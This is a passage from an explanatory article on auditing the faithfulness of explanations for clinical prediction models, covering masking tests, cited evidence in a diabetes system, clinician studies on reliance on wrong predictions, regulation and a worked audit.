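An experiment with a planted shortcut has the same problem. The researchers retrained the model with an artificial yes-or-no flag that usually matched the outcome in the training data but was unrelated to it in the test data. The search met its thresholds for 46% of patients, compared with 93% for the original model, and needed 4.5 times as much evidence. They conclude that a difficult search reliably reveals spurious reasoning. But a model may just be less confident when the cue it relied on most is no longer informative, and an auditor would rarely have a version trained without the shortcut for comparison.

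Some shortcuts should make the search easier. The invented pneumonia model relies only on the metal marker, so a search over image patches would select the patch containing it and stop. The results with the planted flag show some sign of this, since the search succeeded for 55% of patients with the flag and 37% of those without it.

### The missed coma score

One patient in the paper died although the model predicted a low risk. A language model that read the same record correctly predicted death, citing a score of 8 to 10 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which runs from 3 (deeply unconscious) to 15 (fully alert). The researchers report that their search showed the first model had mistakenly relied on stable oxygen levels and ignored the coma score.

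The language model's reasons don't explain the prediction model's output. But selecting hours can't show which measurements the prediction model used, because each hour contains all the vital signs and lab values. The search selected eight hours and the language model eleven. Their overlap was 35.7%, or five of the 14 hours selected by either. If staff recorded coma scores in those five hours, both selections included them.

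To find out whether the coma score affected the model's predictions, a tester would have to hide that score in every hour and leave the other measurements visible. The answer isn't obvious, because three versions of the coma score were among the five most important features in the models that Ravichandran and colleagues studied, which were also trained to predict death in intensive care.

### Thirty citations for one prediction

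A language model can cite individual values instead of whole hours. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in Pediatric Diabetes Outcome Prediction from Multimodal Medical Records* (Palacios, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes Cedar, a system built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that does this. Cedar uses the first 18 months of a young patient's diabetes record to predict outcomes at 24 months, such as high blood pressure or good glucose control. The record combines lab results, medications, social circumstances extracted from social workers' notes and, in type 1 diabetes, summaries from glucose sensors. Cedar's average AUROC was 0.815 in type 2 diabetes and 0.756 in type 1, higher than the averages for conventional machine-learning models. A single prompt to the same language model did about as well, so Cedar mainly adds a list of evidence.

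Each answer starts with the probability, followed by a table of about 30 citations and then the reasoning. Each citation lists a feature, a visit, a value, a direction of effect and an importance. Palacios and colleagues put the probability first so that a length limit can't cut it off. But this order means the table and reasoning can't have influenced the probability. The table is a justification after the fact, which may still be accurate but needs testing.

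Only 4 of 70,246 cited values failed to match the record. A value counts as a match if it is within 0.5 or 5% of the recorded one, whichever is larger. An HbA1c (a measure of average blood glucose) of 7.2% could therefore be cited as 6.8% and still pass, although the treatment goal of below 7% lies between the two. Even a correctly copied value may have played no part in the prediction.

For that question, Palacios and colleagues masked evidence in 110 records and ran the first stage of Cedar again. They kept the names of the ERASER measures but changed the definitions:

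sufficiency = 1 − |p(full record) − p(cited values only)|

comprehensiveness = the share of citations that change the probability by at least 0.10 when masked one at a time

Higher scores are better for both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Sufficiency averaged 0.95 in both types of diabetes, so showing only the cited values changed the probability by about 0.05. Comprehensiveness was 0.08 in type 2 and 0.05 in type 1, so only about one citation in 12 and one in 20, respectively, made a noticeable difference by itself. These figures can't be compared with the 0.111 from *Tree-of-Evidence*, which is the drop in probability after hiding five units together.

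The high sufficiency is less impressive than it looks because the citations cover most of the input. Palacios and colleagues give this as their reason for masking citations one at a time instead of all at once. A random control would show how well 30 randomly chosen values perform, but they ran such a control only for a different test.

The strongest evidence for the citations comes from masking the most important ones together, in the order Cedar ranked them. In type 2 diabetes, masking the top citation moved the probability by 0.11 on average, and masking the top ten moved it by 0.32. Masking ten random values from the same patient's record moved it by only 0.065, averaged over 20 draws. The top citations clearly include evidence that the model uses.

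Part of the difference could come from how the values are grouped. If the top ten include a child's weight score at all three visits, masking them removes the score's whole history, while masking random values will usually leave the score from another visit visible. A stricter control would mask the complete histories of other features.

Palacios and colleagues interpret the low comprehensiveness as a sign that many clues support one another, much as they do for a clinician. It could also mean that the list is padded with citations that contribute little. Masking one citation typically moved the probability by only about 0.01, and a list of ten useful values and 20 unused ones would give much the same result. Masking the 20 least important citations together would help to distinguish redundancy from padding.

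Their error analysis suggests that much of the list may be unnecessary. In 70 of the 82 type 2 cases they reviewed, Cedar cited the patient's earlier status on the outcome it was predicting, usually as the top citation. In 64 of those 70, it predicted that this status would stay the same. Cedar ranked patients more accurately than a rule that repeats the last known status on six of seven outcomes, so the other evidence contributes something. But "no change since the last visit" may explain many predictions better than a table of 30 values.

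The direction column can also mislead. Cedar's label "increases risk" usually refers to harm to the patient, even when the predicted outcome is a good one, such as managing without insulin. A reader could confirm that a cited value matches the record and still misunderstand whether it raised or lowered the predicted chance of that outcome.

### Two specialists and 31 errors

Two pediatric endocrinologists, both of whom co-wrote the study, reviewed 63 type 2 cases. They saw Cedar's citations and reasoning, but not the probability or the true outcome, and named the prediction that the rationale supported. One reviewer's answer matched Cedar's prediction in 92.1% of cases and the other's in 88.9%.

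The researchers deliberately included many cases that Cedar got wrong, 31 of the 63. In 29 of these, at least one specialist chose the same wrong prediction, and in 24 both did. The specialists also rated each rationale for clinical usefulness, and rated those for wrong predictions about as highly as those for correct ones.

The specialists saw only the evidence Cedar had chosen, already labeled by direction, and their task was to say which way it pointed, so a clear explanation should have led them to agree. They might not have made the same mistakes with the full record. But their agreement does show that a doctor who checks only the rationale will probably miss a wrong prediction, because the rationale is persuasive whether or not the prediction is right.

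Cedar's internal checks were no better than plain confidence at finding errors. Palacios and colleagues tested several signals for deciding which patients to leave unscored. Leaving out the 40% whose probabilities were closest to 0.5 raised the AUROC in type 2 diabetes from 0.767 to 0.825. Disagreement between repeated runs helped less. Leaving out patients whose citations the system had flagged lowered the AUROC, mainly because it flagged almost no citations, so the ranking of patients was close to arbitrary. The exhausted searches on MIMIC-IV have yet to be compared with plain confidence in this way.

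### Would another test change the prediction?

Sometimes evidence is missing because nobody has done the test, and the doctor wants to know whether to order it. Kamalov's dementia study, which hid the results of costly tests, also addressed this question. All participants had complete records, so Kamalov could restore the real results and see how much the predicted risk of Alzheimer's dementia changed.

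The study measures how much credit an explanation gives to absent tests:

phantom attribution = total absolute attribution of the absent tests / total absolute attribution of all inputs

This share was 5–10% when one test was hidden and 28–45% when four were hidden, depending on how the model handled the missing results. It also depended on the attribution method's reference value. When the missing results were filled with averages and the same averages served as the reference, the share was exactly zero, because the filled-in values did not differ from the reference. With a sample of real patients as the reference, it was 17.8%.

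Some of this credit is valid, because a model may use the fact that a test is missing. Kamalov acknowledges that the measure can't separate credit for that fact from credit given to invented values.

Language models then turned the attributions into short reports for a doctor. When the instructions didn't say that a test was missing, three open-weight models mentioned it only 48% of the time. Naming the missing tests in the instructions raised this to 88%, but it also led the models to report some available tests as missing. The reports were least reliable on whether a missing test would change the prediction. A statement about this counted as correct if it matched what happened when the real result was restored. The prediction counted as changed if the probability moved by at least 0.10.

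| Instructions for the report | Correct, open-weight models | Correct, Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing tests not mentioned | 39% | 17% |
| Missing tests named | 27% | 6% |
| Fixed template | 41% | 82% |
| Template, with claims checked against the model | 69% | 99.9% |

The open-weight models overestimated how often a test would change the prediction. In 71% of their claims the test was expected to change it, but restoring the result did so in only 26% of the cases they commented on. Claude Sonnet 5.5 erred in the other direction. 76% of its claims were that the test wouldn't change the prediction, and some of those claims were wrong. The models had to guess because the attributions they were given don't show how a new result would affect the prediction.

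The checks worked because they used the patient's actual test result, which a clinic doesn't have before ordering the test. Even with that help, the open-weight models were right only 69% of the time, while always answering "no change" would have been right about 74% of the time.

Kamalov suggests running the model on hypothetical results and basing the statement on those runs. For example, the report could state that a positive amyloid scan would raise the predicted risk from 0.40 to 0.65 and a negative one would lower it to 0.30 (invented numbers). A doctor could weigh these changes against the cost of the scan without anyone having to guess its result.

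## What clinicians and auditors may conclude from a masking test

A hospital deciding whether to show doctors a heatmap next to a model's prediction wants to know whether the heatmap will make care safer. A good masking score supports that conclusion only if every inference in this chain holds:

| Inference | How it can fail | What would test it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The score is good, so the model relies on this evidence | The mask disrupts the model, or a search picked the evidence for its score | A second mask, controls of the same size, a check the search had no access to |
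| The model relies on this evidence, so it relies on something medically sound | The evidence is a metal marker, or an irrelevant property of the right region | Clinical review, edited images, data from other hospitals |
| The evidence is medically sound, so a clinician who sees it will notice errors | The explanation looks just as reasonable when the prediction is wrong | An experiment with clinicians that includes wrong predictions |
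| The clinician notices errors, so patients are better off | The errors wouldn't have affected treatment, or false alarms do more harm | A trial that measures patients' health |

A masking test addresses only the first row, so a heatmap on the metal marker in the invented pneumonia case would pass easily.

A faithful explanation and sound evidence aren't enough for a doctor to notice a model's errors. If a model relies on haze in the lungs for every pneumonia prediction, even when the haze is fluid from heart failure, a doctor can't pick out the wrong predictions by looking at the heatmaps. Explanations should look reasonable when the model is right and unreasonable when it is wrong, a property Jin and colleagues call informative plausibility. Where specialists have outlined the disease, an auditor can check for this property before recruiting any doctors by comparing how well the heatmaps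 match the outlines for correct and for wrong predictions. The 16 heatmap methods that Jin and colleagues tested also fell short on this check.

### When the score is poor

A poor score may come from a bad explanation, duplicate evidence or an unsuitable mask. An auditor can first check how well any explanation of the same size could score. Suppose hiding the ten patches that a heatmap ranks highest lowers the probability by 0.05. If a search finds no ten patches that lower it by more than 0.06, the heatmap is close to the best available, and the evidence is probably duplicated or spread across the film. If the search finds ten that lower it by 0.50, the heatmap has probably missed something. The auditor should then repeat the comparison with another mask, because the search may have found patches that disrupt the model when hidden.

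The auditor next checks whether a copy of the masked evidence stayed visible or the fill restored it. Repeating the test with every copy hidden, or with a different fill, can often answer this. If a large gap remains between the explanation and the best selection, the auditor has good grounds to reject the explanation.

A prediction may be accurate even if its heatmap is useless, so a bad heatmap is not a reason to reject the prediction. A hospital could reasonably show doctors the prediction without the heatmap.

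### Do explanations help clinicians catch errors?

The best-known experiment is a randomized study by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. It involved 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were. Two cases came without AI and set the baseline, an accuracy of 73.0%. Six more came with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw image explanations. The table gives the change from the baseline in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

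| Model | Predictions only | Predictions with explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations showed what was wrong by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The failure therefore seems to lie in how readers interpreted the explanations, not in the explanations' faithfulness. Perhaps a highlighted bone is too indirect a hint that the model is responding to age.

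With the biased model, clinicians who saw explanations were 2.3 points more accurate than those who didn't, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. Explanations may therefore have recovered a useful part of the 11.3 points lost without them, but not all of it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point fall with explanations among its reasons for preferring verification to explanation. But accuracy fell further without explanations, so this experiment doesn't show that explanations do harm.

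The estimates also give a rough idea of how much bias a hospital could tolerate. If its cases mixed the two kinds, then without explanations the model would lower overall accuracy once biased predictions made up more than 2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3) = 20% of cases, and with explanations the threshold would be 4.4 / (4.4 + 9.1) = 33%. The intervals are too wide to establish that these thresholds differ.

An explanation can also raise accuracy just by making people follow the model more often. Suppose a doctor and a model disagree in 100 cases, with the model right in 70 and the doctor in 30. If the doctor accepts the model's answer 60% of the time, whether or not it is right, the doctor is correct in 42 + 12 = 54 cases. If an explanation raises acceptance to 70%, the doctor is correct in 49 + 9 = 58. The doctor is no better at spotting errors, and now overrules the model in only 9 of the 30 cases where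 it is wrong, down from 12.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026), written explanations improved how appropriately participants relied on AI advice overall, but participants corrected wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference well within chance. The paper warns against taking the overall improvement as evidence that explanations help people tell good advice from bad. An experiment that includes only correct advice can't test this, a limitation that *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges.

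A wrong answer may be harder to resist when evidence seems to support it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer 16 dermatology questions each, first alone and then after seeing a language model's answer with citations to guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The physicians could change their answers, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 cases, a physician was right at first and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 8 of the 23 cases where they judged that a citation supported the model's answer, and in 23 of the 25 where they saw no support.

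The experiment didn't assign supportive citations at random, so some of this difference may come from differences between the questions. A wrong answer that is nearly right will have better citations and persuade more people. Still, the result resembles what happened with Cedar, whose rationales led specialists to accept its wrong predictions.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly, and improved decisions in 23 of the 34 that measured that outcome directly. Only six studies measured whether explanations kept clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two of the six found a benefit, and both used explanations designed for that purpose. One deliberately added friction to the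 decision, and the other presented contrasting explanations. In another of the six, clinicians followed the model in 86% of the cases it had misclassified.

Most of these studies are small, with a median of ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated about 60% as having a high risk of bias. In two of the stronger ones, heatmaps seemed to add little to the prediction itself. In one, 35 neurosurgeons reading brain MRIs were 82.5% accurate unaided, 87.7% with the model's prediction and 88.5% with a heatmap as well, but the last increase wasn't statistically significant. In the other, 45 physicians in an emergency department received predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps while treating patients and didn't change their diagnoses.

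Experience offers some protection against wrong advice, but how much is unclear. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false AI findings did not change how often very experienced readers rated a scan as normal, though that result is based on 30 readings. A hospital that tests an explanation only on senior radiologists may therefore underestimate the risk that it will mislead junior ones.

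### The case against explanations, and for them

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, argue that doctors shouldn't rely on current explanation methods for decisions about individual patients. A heatmap shows which area of an image a model used, but not which feature of that area. If the bright area on a chest X-ray covers part of a lung, the model may have used an opacity, the edge of the heart or a texture that no radiologist would recognize. Readers tend to assume that the model used whatever they would have used. Ghassemi and her colleagues would prefer that developers validate models thoroughly, including at other hospitals, though they still consider explanations useful for finding faults in a model.

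Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) reply in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. They accept that many of the concerns are valid, but argue that explanation remains the main tool against losing control of AI systems, and that clinical validation alone can't prevent this. Validation covers only the patients and equipment in the study. If a hospital replaces its scanner a year later, a good result from the old one gives a doctor little reason to trust an odd prediction. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a study that favors explanations. It varied whether the advice was correct and found that clinicians with explanations did better overall at accepting good advice and rejecting bad.

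Both sides accept that explanations can be useful in auditing, and much of what masking tests have found is relevant there. If a pneumonia model fails validation at a new hospital, for example, covering the marker can show why. The two sides disagree about whether a doctor should rely on a heatmap when judging a prediction for a single patient. On that question, the evidence so far supports Ghassemi and colleagues, at least for ordinary heatmaps. Their main objection would hold even if a heatmap scored perfectly on a masking test, because hiding a patch removes the opacity, the heart's edge and the texture together, so the test can't show which of them the model used. The case is stronger for explanations designed to make doctors question a prediction, but two positive studies are weak grounds for using them widely.

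### What regulators ask for

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices. It recommends that manufacturers report performance with confidence intervals and for important subgroups, explain any visualizations in the labeling, and consider testing the clinician and the device together. It also cautions, in a passage that mentions explainability tools, that extra information can detract from understanding. Telling users about a significant risk may not be enough to control it, and Jabbour and colleagues found much the same with their biased model.

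The FDA's draft guidance makes only nonbinding recommendations, so it doesn't require a faithfulness test. It was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made finalizing it a top priority for the fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

Some clinical software is not regulated as a medical device. According to Mondaq's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, such software must not analyze medical images or signals, must work with ordinary medical information such as lab results or discharge summaries, must offer options instead of commands, and must let clinicians review the basis of each recommendation for themselves. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed the last condition. Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?* explains that a summary of the software's approach now needs only enough detail for the intended clinician to understand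 the basis of the recommendation. A fluent but unfaithful explanation could make a clinician feel they understand that basis when they don't.

Articles 13, 14 and 86 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, deal with interpreting or explaining AI output, but none of them requires a faithfulness test. The Act treats AI in medical devices as high-risk if the device needs outside certification. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output. Where applicable, the instructions must describe what the system can provide to help explain that output. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interpret its output correctly and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them, but it covers a separate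 list of uses, which includes emergency triage and eligibility for public healthcare and leaves out most diagnostic devices.

As adopted, the Act applies the high-risk rules to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Manufacturers should check the current consolidated text before relying on these dates.

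### A worked audit

Auditors have no prescribed test, so they have to design one. Suppose two hospitals use the same pneumonia model, which takes a chest X-ray and the patient's age. The model divides each X-ray into 196 patches, and a heatmap ranks them.

1. **Fix the claim, the units and the budget in advance.** The claim here is that when the model predicts pneumonia, its probability depends more on the ten highest-ranked patches than on similar patches of lung. The auditor also sets a pass mark: the margin over the matched control must be at least 0.05, with the whole 95% interval above that. A second claim, that the ten patches are enough to support the prediction, gets the same pass mark.
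2. **Choose the number of patients.** The interval extends about 1.96 × SD / √n on either side of the average, where SD is the standard deviation of the margin between patients. With an SD of 0.3, 400 patients give an interval of ±0.03, but a subgroup of 120 gives only ±0.05.
3. **Use at least two masks with different weaknesses.** This audit uses healthy-looking tissue and grey patches. Grey and black patches would be a poor pair, because both can cause missingness bias.
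4. **Add two controls.** One hides ten random patches. The other hides ten patches of lung at a similar height, outside the highlighted area, which is a strict control when pneumonia affects both lungs.
5. **Report both measures, with intervals and by subgroup.** The auditor chooses the subgroups before seeing any results, and also counts the patients for whom the heatmap beat the matched control.
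6. **Plant a shortcut.** The auditor trains a copy of the model on films with a small mark added to most of the pneumonia cases. Removing the mark shows whether the copy relies on it. If it does, the heatmap should highlight it.
7. **List everything that stayed visible.** Here that includes the patient's age.

The sample report below is invented. It covers 400 patients for whom the model predicted pneumonia, with one film per patient. A positive margin favors the heatmap.

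| Measure and mask | Heatmap | Random | Matched | Margin over matched (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comprehensiveness, healthy tissue | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.13 (0.10 to 0.16) |
| Comprehensiveness, grey | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.09 (0.06 to 0.12) |
| Sufficiency gap, healthy tissue | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.12 (0.09 to 0.15) |
| Sufficiency gap, grey | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.02 (−0.01 to 0.05) |

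For comprehensiveness with healthy tissue, the margins by subgroup were:

| Subgroup | Patients | Margin over matched (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital A | 250 | 0.17 (0.13 to 0.21) |
| Hospital B | 150 | 0.06 (0.01 to 0.11) |
| Standing films | 280 | 0.18 (0.14 to 0.22) |
| Portable films, taken in bed | 120 | 0.02 (−0.03 to 0.07) |

The tests never masked age. With the same measure and mask, the heatmap did better than the matched control for 271 of the 400 patients. In the copy with the planted shortcut, the heatmap highlighted the mark on 83 of 100 films where removing the mark changed the prediction.

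| Conclusion | Supported? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On average, the prediction depends more on the highlighted patches than on similar patches of lung | Yes | The margin passes with both masks |
| The highlighted patches are enough to support the prediction | No | The margin fails with the grey mask, and a gap of 0.29 remains even with healthy tissue |
| The heatmap is faithful on portable films | Unresolved | The interval runs from below zero to above the pass mark |
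| The next patient's heatmap is faithful | No | The heatmap did no better than the control for 129 patients |
| The model recognizes signs of pneumonia in the highlighted patches | No | The test hid whole patches, whatever they contained |
| The model uses no shortcuts | No | The heatmap missed the planted mark on 17 films, and the model may also rely on age |
| Doctors will catch more errors with the heatmap | No | No doctors took part |

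Most of the portable films came from hospital B, so the weak results for both subgroups may have the same cause. Testing a larger sample of portable films would be the next step before anyone shows heatmaps on them.

To test whether the heatmaps help doctors, the hospitals could randomly assign doctors to see the prediction alone, the prediction with its heatmap, or the prediction with another patient's heatmap. The cases should include many wrong predictions. If doctors do just as well with another patient's heatmap, any benefit doesn't come from the heatmap's faithfulness to the model. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a similar check, in which researchers shuffled the contributions in an explanation without telling the doctors. That check used only ten cases, too few to detect anything but a large effect.
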